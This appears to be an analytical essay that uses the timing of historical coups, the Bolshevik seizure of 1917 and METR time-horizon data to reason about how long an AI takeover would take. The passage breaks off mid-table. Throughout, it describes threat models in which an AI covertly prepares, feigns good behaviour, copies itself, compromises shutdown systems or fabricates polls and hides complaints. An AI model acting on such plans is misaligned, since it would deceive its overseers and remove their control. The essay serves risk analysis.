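# How long coups, conquests and takeovers took, and what that suggests about AI takeover

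## Why would the length of a coup matter for AI, and how is it measured?

To seize power is to take control of a state, a territory or an organisation against the will of the people who hold it. In a military coup, officers turn their troops on the government. In a palace coup, members of a ruler's own circle remove the ruler. In a hostile takeover, a buyer takes control of a company against its board's wishes. Some seizures of power are over in a night, but conquerors who founded a state by uniting rival ones often needed decades.

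Historians mostly ask why coups and conquests succeed or fail. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence have begun to use the same cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, has used the conquistadors to argue that a small force with a modest edge can occasionally take over a much larger society. His argument is about strength, but the length of a takeover also matters because it bears on how far ahead an AI system would have to plan to take power from humans.

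An AI takeover means AI systems gaining control over human affairs that humans did not grant and cannot take back. A company that lets software run its purchasing has not been taken over, because it granted that control and can switch the software off. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, describes the usual worry that AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human interests may prefer a world in which they are fully in control. The paper lists human takeover, by whoever controls superintelligence, as a separate challenge, so a general who uses AI to seize a country counts as a human takeover.

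### The argument from time

An AI system that can't keep following its own plan for nearly as long as a takeover takes could not complete one, and a system that gives no weight to outcomes that far ahead would have no reason to start. Either limit seems to make a system less dangerous, and the longer a takeover takes, the more reassuring a given limit is.

The argument conflates an agent's planning horizon with its goal horizon, but the two can differ. The planning horizon is how far ahead the agent must foresee and arrange events for its plan to work. The goal horizon is how far into the future it cares about the results of its actions. Someone who plants an oak for their great-grandchildren has a goal horizon of a century but a planning horizon of about an afternoon.

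The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman base their argument on planning. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, they doubt that an AI would win by playing "3-dimensional chess" against humanity, partly because small measurement errors grow into large prediction errors, so extra intelligence helps less the further ahead anyone looks. One reply is that many things worth planning for are not chaotic in this way. Money and technology, for example, accumulate over decades along fairly steady trends. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) gives the version of the argument based on goals, with six months as the example of T.

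Researchers who worry about AI takeover usually have systems with long-term goals in mind. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that helps to plan a new city, then fabricates polls and hides complaints until the city is built with the layout it considers optimal. According to the paper, long-horizon goals like this one make misalignment harder to address. But *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes the feared systems as having hidden objectives that are "long-term" or "broadly-scoped", and an agent with a very broad goal might seek control even if its deadline were only days away.

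The clearest formal statement of the argument is in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), which defines an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only N time steps ahead. Such an agent will never begin a plan to invest in new capabilities that take more than N steps to pay off. The paper describes this short-sightedness as a safety feature.

This result is narrower than the informal argument needs. It rules out investments whose benefits arrive only after N, but it allows a long run of moves that each bring a benefit within N, because the agent plans afresh at every step. Suppose N is 30 days. The agent earns money in January because money is useful in January, spends it on computing power in February because that is useful in February, and so on. By December it may hold a strong position that it never planned for. A staged takeover, meaning one made in successive steps that each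 use powers gained in the step before, could in principle happen entirely this way. N should then be compared with the longest wait between a sacrifice and its reward, which may be a small fraction of T.

For this argument, T should be the shortest time in which a takeover could work. Historical cases show how long people actually took, which was often longer than they needed.

### Preparation, execution, consolidation

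The philosopher Nick Bostrom split an AI takeover into phases in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, lists four. In the pre-criticality phase, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes increasingly able to help improve itself. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the seed AI becomes the main source of its own improvement, causing an intelligence explosion. In the covert preparation phase, the AI makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes from human control if it needs to. In the overt implementation phase, the AI carries out the plan, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition.

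Bostrom's last two phases line up fairly well with the measures that suit a human seizure:

| Measure | Begins with | Ends with | Nearest phase in Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation time | The first deliberate step towards the seizure | The first open move | Covert preparation |
| Execution time | The first open move | Control of the target, or failure | Overt implementation |
| Consolidation time | First control | The point from which no rival can realistically reverse it | None of its own |

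An AI that killed everyone at the outset would not need a phase of securing its power, because it would have no rivals left. Human usurpers need the population alive to pay taxes and staff the ministries, so they spend months or years making sure that nobody overthrows them. A short goal horizon would hinder a takeover most during this phase. Carlsmith's earlier *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that short-sighted agents are more likely to give up power once they are "done with it".

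Bostrom's first two phases have no good counterpart in a coup. The closest is an officer's career, during which the officer gains rank, friends and troops before any plot exists.

Execution time alone can also mislead, because a coup or AI takeover that is carried out quickly may have taken a long time to prepare. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that, by the time a model's scheming is discovered, the model has already made many copies of itself and compromised the systems designed to shut it down. Execution would then take almost no time, because the covert work had already settled the outcome.

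### When does a seizure start?

Preparation starts with the first deliberate step towards taking this particular target. A grudge, an ambition or a career that later turns out to be useful does not count. In practice the first datable step is often a conversation in which one person asks another to join. The first open move is the first act that the target could not mistake for ordinary business, such as troops leaving barracks without orders or a bidder publishing an offer that the board has refused. Control begins when the target's officials, soldiers or managers take their instructions from the new holder. The end of consolidation is a matter of judgement, and nobody could have identified it with confidence at the time, so a range of dates is more honest than a single day.

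The count includes failed attempts, because leaving them out would bias the durations towards those of successful ones. An attempt that fails during execution has a preparation time and an execution time but no consolidation time, while a plot that the police break up in advance has only a preparation time.

The measured length of a coup depends heavily on the rule for when it starts. In an invented case, five officers meet to discuss overthrowing their government. Twenty-six weeks later, 3,000 soldiers move on the capital, and within 12 hours they hold it. By the rules just given, preparation took 26 weeks and execution took 12 hours. But the officers' leader had wanted the government gone for six years, ever since it passed him over for promotion, and he had met the other four at the military academy 22 years before the coup. Counting from the academy would make the same coup about 16,000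 times as long as counting from when the soldiers moved.

The length of a real takeover also depends on when you start counting. The Bolshevik takeover lasted days if counted from the seizure of Petrograd in 1917, but about 15 years if counted from 1902, when Lenin published his case for a party of professional revolutionaries. The start date is harder to settle because witnesses have reasons to move it. A prosecutor may want to show that a conspiracy was old and elaborate, while a victor may want to claim either a spontaneous rising or a lifetime of foresight, depending on the audience.

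An AI's preparation time might have no natural length. *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, argues that a digital entity that does not age could choose to hold back and work covertly for far longer than humans usually plan ahead. *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an artificial superintelligence would prefer faster plans, all else equal, because a plan that takes a week leaves fewer chances for something to go wrong.

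How long it makes sense to prepare depends on the risk of discovery. If that risk were, hypothetically, 2 per cent a week, a plot would have a 59 per cent chance of staying secret for 26 weeks (0.98 to the power of 26) and about a 1 in 37,000 chance of staying secret for ten years. Waiting for decades makes sense only for an agent whose weekly risk is very close to zero, or whose behaviour in the meantime would look innocent even under inspection. Human plotters rarely meet either condition, which is one reason to expect them to spend less time preparing than a patient AI might.

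### Calendar time, labour time and planning horizon

The invented coup also shows the difference between three quantities that people tend to call "how long it took". Calendar time is the 26 weeks and 12 hours from start to finish. Labour time is the sum of the hours everybody worked. Planning horizon is how far ahead the plotters had to plan.

The five officers each work on the plot for 10 hours a week over 26 weeks, which together comes to 1,300 person-hours. The 3,000 soldiers act for 12 hours each, which adds 36,000. The total of 37,300 person-hours is more than 18 years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year, and over 96 per cent of it falls in the last half-day.

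None of those figures measures how far ahead anyone had to plan. In the third week the officers are deciding whom to approach next. Because that depends on how the last approach went, they cannot sensibly plan week 20 yet and do not try. They fix the date only in week 23, when a suitable occasion arises. So no officer has to foresee more than about three weeks, although the plot lasts half a year. A different coup of the same length could require much more foresight if, for instance, its leader had to place allies in particular posts years before they would be useful.

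Most of the 26 weeks went on coordination delay, the time spent recruiting, persuading, informing or waiting for other people. Some of the rest went on irreducible steps, such as the soldiers' journey to the capital, which would take about as long however fast or well coordinated the agent was. Only a couple of steps were decisive moves, meaning that failure would probably have ended the attempt and success made reversal much harder. Winning over the commander of the capital's garrison would count as one.

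### METR's hours are a different kind of hour

One widely quoted measurement of AI systems is also given in hours, so readers may be tempted to compare it with the length of a coup. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, publishes a task time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The usual rate is 50 per cent, following *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the metric and estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3.

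According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled contractors with about five years of relevant experience on average attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts sets the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length t. In the simplest form, the log-odds of success are a − b·log(t), where a and b are fitted for each model. The odds are even when this equals zero, so the 50 per cent horizon is the t at which log(t) = a/b.

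Measured time horizons have risen quickly. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that they have doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. In early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, though Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. On 20 November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue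 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

Now take 16 hours and a doubling every four months, and ask naively when an AI would be "long enough" for the invented coup:

| Figure from the invented coup | Hours | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer's work within a three-week look-ahead | 30 | 0.9 | Under 4 months |
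| The five officers' plotting | 1,300 | 6.3 | About 2 years |
| Calendar length | 4,380 | 8.1 | About 2 years 8 months |
| All labour, soldiers included | 37,300 | 11.2 | About 3 years 9 months |

The answer depends almost entirely on which row somebody picks, and no row is a valid comparison.

Calendar length is the worst measure of a coup to compare with METR's time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and METR states that it is not the length of time an agent can act alone. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. METR also counts only the time a person spends working, whereas a plotter spends most of a half-year plot off work or waiting for replies, which doesn't make the task harder.

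Total labour also fails as a comparison, because many people can split the work. METR gives the example of solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems, which it treats as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. The same reasoning applies to three thousand soldiers guarding buildings for 12 hours. METR's idea of a long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they already tried. What the five officers were doing resembled that, so the planning horizon is the closest match to METR's measure, though the resemblance is weak.

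METR's tasks involve different work from a coup. They are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, with clear success criteria that a computer can check. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work, and most of these differences also separate the tasks from a coup. None of the tasks in the original study involved interacting with other autonomous agents, few involved a scarce resource, and very few were punishing of single mistakes. Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no help with the larger questions people use it to answer. That goes too far, since a steep rise in the length of tasks AI can complete is evidence that it can sustain coherent work for longer. But he has a point when the task is persuading a nervous brigadier.

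Results from messier work support the caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. On that evidence, the task length at which agents succeed half the time on OpenAI's in-house research is a few hours at most. The type of task mattered as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Naam argues from such figures, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do on real research. The comparison is rough because the systems and scoring differ. OpenAI's figure for four-to-eight-hour tasks also rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per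 cent in October. METR's November update supports caution about AI's judgement too, as its staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America.

The time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps, so doublings in one part of the scale are an unreliable guide to doublings in another.

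Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar even for software. It is lower still for a seizure of power, because a plotter who fails usually cannot try again as a programmer can. If an attempt needs five independent steps to go right, an agent that manages each one half the time succeeds in about 3 per cent of attempts. At 80 per cent a step, it succeeds in about a third.

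## How long do military and palace coups take to prepare and carry out?

Most coups are over within about a day of the first open move, but the plotters have usually spent weeks or months preparing. The evidence on preparation time is weaker, partly because plotters have good reasons not to keep written records. Political scientists have counted coups carefully but have done little to measure how long they take.

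### What the coup datasets count

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts in 94 countries, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by members of the military or another part of the state to unseat the chief executive. The requirement that they belong to the state excludes foreign invasions and popular uprisings, and would probably have excluded the Bolshevik seizure of power in October 1917.

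In this dataset, a coup attempt succeeds if its perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. Powell and Thyne concede that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it is easy to check and it settles awkward cases such as the Soviet coup of August 1991, which counts as a failure because its leaders deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. An alternative test, whether the plotters installed the government they wanted, is harder to apply because outsiders rarely know what plotters wanted, and some don't want to govern at all. The leaders of the 2005 coup in Mauritania, for example, held elections and banned members of the military from standing.

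Marshall and Marshall (2019) use a longer test in *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook*, written for the Center for Systemic Peace, a research organisation. They count a coup as successful only if the new executive exercises effective authority for at least a month. They also list plots and alleged plots, but are less confident in their coverage of those.

The largest of the three lists, the *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center, now has 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Even without the conspiracies, that is nearly twice Powell and Thyne's total. It covers more years and also includes coups by rebels.

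Powell and Thyne have kept adding to their list since 2010. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral dissertation, cites 245 successful coups from their data for 1950–2024. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, a guide for American policymakers, gives a total of more than 490 successful and failed coups since 1950. These totals may soon change. Powell warned on 29 August 2026 that updates in the coming weeks would bring substantial revisions.

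Meeting a success rule does not show that a new ruler is secure. Major Johnny Paul Koroma overthrew the president of Sierra Leone in May 1997 and passed both the seven-day and one-month tests, but Nigerian troops removed him in February 1998 (Marshall and Marshall). The rules show only that execution has ended, and consolidating power can take far longer than a month.

The lists contain even less information about preparation. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours because the press often misses real plots and governments invent others to justify repression. Of the doubtful events they checked in earlier datasets, 167 involved no overt challenge to the ruler. Leaving out plots and rumours makes the count of coups more reliable, but it also removes every plot that failed before its first open move.

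### Has anyone measured how long coups last?

Nobody appears to have published a distribution of coup durations. The main datasets record the date a coup began but not when it ended. *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, studies how coups unfold, but Singh built his database of attempts from 1950 to 2000 to explain why coups succeed or fail, not to time them.

The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* describes individual coups, some in enough detail to time them. In Haiti in April 1970, the crews of three coastguard ships shelled the presidential palace for parts of two days, failed to start a wider revolt, and sailed to the American base at Guantánamo on the third day. In 1989, four officers kidnapped Haiti's ruler, Prosper Avril, at about 4 or 5 a.m. Guardsmen rescued him at the airport, and the attempt collapsed when a general refused the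 rebels' offer of the presidency.

A coup's measured duration can also depend a lot on whether related events are counted as one coup or several. In Congo-Brazzaville the army ousted the president on 3 August 1968 and reinstated him a day later. An officer then set up a rival council, fighting broke out at the end of the month, and on 4 September the officer announced that the president had resigned. Powell and Thyne list two coups, while the appendix treats the whole month as one.

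The average coup takes about 13 hours once physically launched, according to the strategist Edward Luttwak, who wrote a well-known handbook on coups in 1968. This is the only published average that bears on the question. Time reported it in *How to Seize a Country*, a review of the handbook, but did not explain how Luttwak arrived at it, so the figure is best treated as an informed estimate.

### Eleven coups, timed by hand

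The table below is hand-compiled from general historical accounts and, for Niger, news reports. The cases are mostly famous ones, not a random sample. All times are approximate, and the preparation times are much less certain than the execution times.

| Coup | First deliberate step | Preparation time | Execution time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia 1762 (Catherine the Great against her husband, Peter III) | Her allies recruit Guards officers, early 1762 | 3–6 months | 30 hours | Succeeded |
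| USSR 1964 (party leaders against Nikita Khrushchev) | Leonid Brezhnev and others sound out colleagues, spring 1964 | 6 months | 1 day | Succeeded |
| Ghana 1966 (army and police against Kwame Nkrumah) | Officers discuss a coup, 1965 | Up to a year | 12 hours | Succeeded |
| Greece 1967 (colonels against a civilian government) | The colonels settle on a coup, winter 1966–67 | A few months | 5 hours | Succeeded |
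| Chile 1973 (armed forces against Salvador Allende) | Officers of the three services start to coordinate, end of June 1973 | 10 weeks | 8 hours | Succeeded |
| Portugal 1974 (junior officers against Marcelo Caetano) | The officers debate a coup, late 1973 | 5 months | 18 hours | Succeeded |
| Japan 1936 (junior officers against the civilian and military leadership) | The officers start planning a rising, winter 1935–36 | 1–2 months | 3½ days | Failed |
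| Germany 1944 (army officers against Adolf Hitler) | Conspirators adapt the army's emergency plan, autumn 1943 | 10 months | 12 hours | Failed |
| USSR 1991 (hardliners against Mikhail Gorbachev) | The hardliners draft plans for emergency rule, early August 1991 | 2 weeks | 3 days | Failed |
| Turkey 2016 (a faction of the armed forces against Recep Tayyip Erdoğan) | Disputed | At least a week, probably months | 12 hours | Failed |
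| Niger 2026 (mutinous soldiers against Abdourahamane Tchiani) | Unknown | Unknown | 17 hours | Failed |

The median execution time is about 17 hours, close to Luttwak's average. None of the six successful coups took much more than a day to carry out. The median preparation time, where one is available, is around four or five months, roughly 200 times the median execution time.

Different starting points would change the preparation column a lot. The Portuguese officers first met in September 1973 to complain about promotion rules, and counting from that meeting adds more than two months. The head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, ordered studies of emergency rule in December 1990, and counting from then would lengthen the Soviet coup's preparation from two weeks to eight months. Some of the German conspirators had been plotting against Hitler since 1938. The execution column would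 change less, because shots and broadcasts are easier to date than conversations.

Not every case in the table is clearly a coup. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him by a vote of the party's Central Committee, which had the authority to do it. His removal counts as a palace coup, but it would probably not meet Powell and Thyne's requirement that a coup be illegal.

It is still unsettled whether the Niger case was a coup attempt. The government described a mutiny, while allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes an apparent attempt to seize power, and Powell has tentatively coded it as a coup attempt. State media spoke of "hundreds of disaffected soldiers", according to The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026). The first shots came at about 1 a.m. on 29 August, state television went off air for a little over an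 hour, and loyal troops with Russian support retook the main air base early that evening, according to allAfrica's *Emmanuel Macron sous le feu des accusations de l'aes* (2026). An attempt in Benin in December 2025 was similarly brief, with the government back in full control a day later, according to allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*.

### Why is execution so short?

One explanation is that plotters have to finish before the state can respond. The best-known source for this view is Luttwak's handbook, revised as Luttwak (2016), *Coup d'État*. A coup force is usually a tiny part of the army. In two examples that Time takes from the handbook, 500 of Ghana's 10,000 soldiers (5 per cent) overthrew Nkrumah, and 3,500 of South Korea's 600,000 (about 0.6 per cent) put General Park Chung Hee in power.

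Forces of that size could not defeat the rest of the army in a war. They can win only while most other units do not yet know what is happening, have no orders, or are too far away to intervene. Delay gives the government time to find loyal commanders and move their troops, so a plot that needs a week of open fighting has probably failed.

Singh thinks this makes coups sound too much like battles. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017), a review of Singh's book, explains his reasoning. Both sides in a coup belong to the same country and want to rule it, so they are reluctant to wreck it in a civil war. Officers who see that their side is losing usually surrender or flee. Singh also rejects the idea that a coup is like an election, in which officers back the side they agree with. He interviewed officers who had lived through coups in Ghana, and most told him that they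 had joined the side they thought would win and that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.

Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect everyone else to choose. Suppose an officer assigns a value of 1 to being on the winning side, −9 to backing a coup that fails, because he would face a firing squad, and −1 to backing a government that falls, because he would lose his job. If he thinks the coup has a probability p of winning, backing it is worth p − 9(1 − p) to him, and staying loyal is worth (1 − p) − p. Backing the coup is the better choice only when p is above five-sixths, or about 83 per cent.

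With these invented numbers, an officer who thinks the coup has an 80 per cent chance of success stays loyal, and one who puts it at 85 per cent joins. His joining then makes the coup look stronger to the next officer. Opinion can therefore tip within hours, for or against the coup. In Singh's account, successful plotters create the impression that they have already won, which he calls "making a fact", and this is why the first broadcast matters so much. Either side can prevail without winning many fights.

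The Soviet coup of 1991 is Singh's main example from outside Ghana. The junta had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who opposed it. But Yeltsin's side persuaded soldiers and the public that the junta was a group of feeble old men whose troops were deserting them. The junta's members began to doubt that anyone would obey them and cancelled their attack on the parliament, and the coup soon failed.

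Singh also finds that coups led by senior officers succeed more often, which he attributes to their greater ability to make victory look certain. In the review *Seizing Power* (2016), Sutton is not fully convinced, because the statistical case rests only on the leaders' rank and the results of earlier coups, and rank could matter because generals command more troops. The objection is fair, and it means Luttwak's account could still be right. A general's coup might be quick because everyone expects it to win, because the general has more tanks nearby, or both.

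Orbach, a historian who has studied the German and Japanese attempts, accepts the coordination theory in general but objects to how Singh applies it. He calls Singh's study period, 1950 to 2000, arbitrary because it leaves out the many coups between the world wars. Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, so some of his conclusions may apply only there. Orbach objects most to Singh's claim that ideology and civilians hardly matter.

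In Germany on 20 July 1944, many officers wavered while they were unsure whether Hitler had survived the bomb. Once the radio announced that he was alive, even some of the plot's supporters began to abandon it. The conspirators kept insisting that the whole army was with them, but nobody believed them, because both sides assumed that soldiers indoctrinated by the Nazis would not turn against Hitler while he was alive.

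The Japanese attempt failed because the emperor opposed it. On 26 February 1936, more than a thousand soldiers under junior officers killed several leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. In the first few hours, the senior officers who sympathised with them seemed to have the upper hand. Then the emperor ordered the army to put the rising down and said he would lead the Imperial Guard against it himself if his generals did not act. The rebels regarded his authority as divine, so they could not challenge his order. It still took three days to end the rising, because the generals wanted to avoid a battle in the capital.

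Turkey is Orbach's third counterexample. The plotters seized a television station and broadcast that they were in charge, as the theory would suggest. But they had failed to kill or capture Erdoğan, who addressed the country through an aide's phone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that it is almost impossible for plotters to control what everybody hears in a modern country with many channels.

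These objections change the explanation of what makes a victory believable more than the explanation of why coups are short. In all three of Orbach's cases, officers were still working out who would win, and a single piece of news did much to settle the question. Coups have also continued despite phones and social media. allAfrica counts 11 successful military takeovers and five failed attempts in Africa from 2020 to late 2025.

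The two slowest attempts in the table, Japan in 1936 and the USSR in 1991, were also the two in which the plotters stopped pressing ahead. Orbach describes the young Japanese officers as almost paralysed whenever they met a senior officer. On Singh's theory, such a pause is dangerous because every waiting officer can see that the coup has stalled. But a coup that is already in trouble is also likely to drag on, so the delays may have resulted from the coups' troubles rather than caused them.

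Other governments have little time to react either. The Council on Foreign Relations guide gives American officials the first 12 hours to find out who is in control and how the crisis is likely to go. Five of the eleven attempts in the table were over within 12 hours.

### Why is preparation so long?

Plotters need help, and everyone they ask might give them away. This risk compounds with each recruit, as it does with each week of waiting. If each recruit had a 2 per cent chance of exposing the plot, whether by informing on it, talking too freely or coming under suspicion, a plot with 10 recruits would have an 82 per cent chance of staying secret. That chance would fall to 36 per cent with 50 recruits and 13 per cent with 100.

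This explains why most of the soldiers in a coup are not conspirators. If all 500 soldiers in Ghana had known about the plan in advance, at the same 2 per cent risk, it would have had about a 1 in 24,000 chance of staying secret. Ordinary soldiers therefore tend to learn what they are doing on the night, and they take part because their officers order them to. The result is a long preparation involving few people and a short execution involving many. (An AI-enabled coup, in which software did the work of some of these people, would change the sums.)

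Recruiting carefully also takes time. A plotter has to find out who is unhappy, get to know them, and hint before asking. Suppose that spending a week on each person cuts the risk that approaching them exposes the plot from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. A plot with 50 recruits would then have a 78 per cent chance of secrecy instead of 36 per cent. But recruiting one person a week takes nearly a year, and those who already know can let something slip while they wait. If each has a 0.05 per cent chance of doing so in any week, the overall chance of secrecy falls to about 41 per cent.

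On the same assumptions, a hasty plot that recruits all 50 people in five weeks, at the original 2 per cent, has about a 34 per cent chance. The careful plot's chance is only slightly higher, and doubling the weekly risk would make it lower than the hasty plot's. The numbers are invented, but they suggest why human plots tend to last months rather than days or years.

Real plots may do better than the 36 per cent suggests. In the Cline Center data, 880 of 1,161 events, or 76 per cent, got as far as an open attempt. That figure is biased upward because plots that members quietly dropped went unrecorded, as did many that police quietly broke up. Some of the recorded conspiracies may have been invented. Such data can't provide a reliable estimate of the risk per recruit.

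Exposure doesn't always end a plot. In 1762 the arrest of one conspirator led Catherine's allies to act the next morning, before he could talk. The Turkish plotters reportedly started several hours early because they feared discovery. In 1964 Khrushchev received a warning about the plot through his son but did little about it. A leak can shorten preparation, which is another reason not to read the months in the table as the time plotters thought they needed.

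The two palace coups in the table were not especially quick to prepare, even though plotters in a palace coup already work beside the ruler and need few troops. Brezhnev's group spent months canvassing because it needed the backing of the Central Committee, which had rescued Khrushchev from an attempt to remove him in 1957. A palace coup may need fewer people, but they are senior, have much to lose, and see the ruler regularly.

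The plotters in such coups may have less to do afterwards, because most of the regime stays in place. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* lists 78 successful coups against autocratic rulers between 1970 and 2006, of which 40 replaced the leader but kept the regime. These were not all palace coups, but they suggest that removing one person is often enough for the plotters' purposes.

### Chile as a precedent for AI takeover

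*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) matches six kinds of AI catastrophe with historical precedents. It pairs one of the coups in the table, Chile in 1973, with "sudden loss of control", another name for an AI takeover. Allende's coalition raised its share of the vote from 36 per cent in 1970 to 44 per cent in March 1973. Six months later the armed forces overthrew him, and the dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years.

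Chin sees the coup as evidence that a powerful group with different aims can take control of an established system fairly quickly, and that this is hard to prevent or reverse. Chin acknowledges that humans carried out the whole coup, but thinks a sufficiently autonomous AI might one day orchestrate something similar through remote coordination. Chin adds that this would be even worse if the AI gave as few signs of its intentions as covert human conspirators do.

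The comparison works well for execution and for how hard the coup was to undo. The coup ended decades of democratic government in eight hours, and Allende's growing vote did not prevent it. The coup is a weaker example of a takeover without warning. A tank regiment had attacked the presidential palace on 29 June, and in August the head of the army, who opposed a coup, resigned under pressure from his own officers. By then, Chileans were openly discussing a possible coup.

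Chile's ten weeks of preparation in the table are the time it took people who could already seize the country to agree to do it. The armed forces had spent generations acquiring their weapons, bases and habit of obedience. General Augusto Pinochet, the new head of the army, committed himself only two days before the coup.

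## How long did the Bolshevik seizure of 1917 take?

The Bolsheviks took Petrograd, then Russia's capital, with about a day of open force. Their leaders had voted for an uprising only two weeks earlier. They needed several more years to defeat everyone who wanted to reverse the takeover. The seizure is easier to time than most coups because the party kept minutes that let historians follow its arguments about timing almost meeting by meeting.

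Strikes and a mutiny brought down Tsar Nicholas II in February 1917. A Provisional Government, led by Alexander Kerensky from July, took over until voters could elect a Constituent Assembly to design a new political system. Workers and soldiers elected their own councils, the soviets. The Petrograd Soviet had more support among soldiers than the government did, but its moderate socialist leaders did not try to govern. The Bolsheviks, Vladimir Lenin's Marxist party, wanted the soviets to replace the government.

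Russia still used the Julian calendar, which ran 13 days behind the Western one, so the October Revolution happened in November by Western dates. Historians of 1917 mostly use the Russian dates, known as Old Style, and so does the text below.

| Event | Old Style | New Style |
|---|---|---|
| The Tsar falls | 23 February–2 March 1917 | 8–15 March 1917 |
| Lenin returns from Switzerland and presents his April Theses | 3–4 April | 16–17 April |
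| July Days | 3–7 July | 16–20 July |
| Kornilov affair | 27–31 August | 9–13 September |
| Lenin writes letters demanding a rising | 12–14 September | 25–27 September |
| The Petrograd Soviet sets up the Military Revolutionary Committee | 9–20 October | 22 October–2 November |
| The Bolshevik Central Committee votes for a rising | 10 October | 23 October |
| Rising in Petrograd | 24–26 October | 6–8 November |
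| Struggle for Moscow | 25 October–2 November | 7–15 November |
| The Bolsheviks close the Constituent Assembly | 6 January 1918 | 19 January 1918 |
| The Bolsheviks take Vladivostok, the last major city their opponents held in the civil war | 12 October 1922 | 25 October 1922 |

In his April Theses, Lenin told the Bolsheviks to give the new government no support. He came home demanding an immediate socialist revolution, but according to the encyclopedia entry *October Revolution*, he backed off when he saw how few people wanted one, even in his own party. In the July Days, armed sailors, soldiers and workers could have overthrown the government. Read (2014) explains in *Revolutions (Russian Empire)* that it survived only because no left-wing party would lead an overthrow. The government then jailed many leading Bolsheviks, and Lenin went into hiding. In *Lenin Summons to Insurrection*, a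 chapter of his history of the revolution, Leon Trotsky counts 111 days before Lenin could come out again.

The party recovered at the end of August, when General Lavr Kornilov, the army's commander-in-chief, sent troops towards Petrograd. The Bolsheviks helped stop him, and their popularity rose sharply. Victor Serge, a revolutionary who wrote a history of these events, dates the first majority for a Bolshevik resolution in the Petrograd Soviet to 31 August, and in the Moscow Soviet to 6 September.

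A week later Lenin wrote from Finland that the party must seize power at once. The Central Committee rejected his letters within hours of receiving them. On 10 October he argued his case in person at a secret meeting and won ten votes to two, though the resolution set no date.

The Military Revolutionary Committee (MRC), which carried out the rising, formally belonged to the Petrograd Soviet, but the Bolsheviks dominated it. Its official job was to monitor the government's troop movements. Between 21 and 24 October it took control of most of the city's garrison. Early on the 24th Kerensky tried to stop it by closing the main Bolshevik newspaper, ordering arrests and summoning loyal troops. The MRC resisted, began an open attack before dawn on the 25th, and captured the ministers in the Winter Palace at about 2 a.m. on the 26th.

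### Two days, two weeks, eight months, fourteen years or five years

| Length | Start | End | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| About two days | Kerensky acts against the Bolsheviks, 24 October | The ministers' arrest, 26 October | How long did the open struggle for the capital last? |
| About two weeks | The Central Committee's vote, 10 October | The ministers' arrest | How long did the party take to act on its decision? |
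| About eight months | The Tsar's fall | The ministers' arrest | How long did the opportunity take to develop? |
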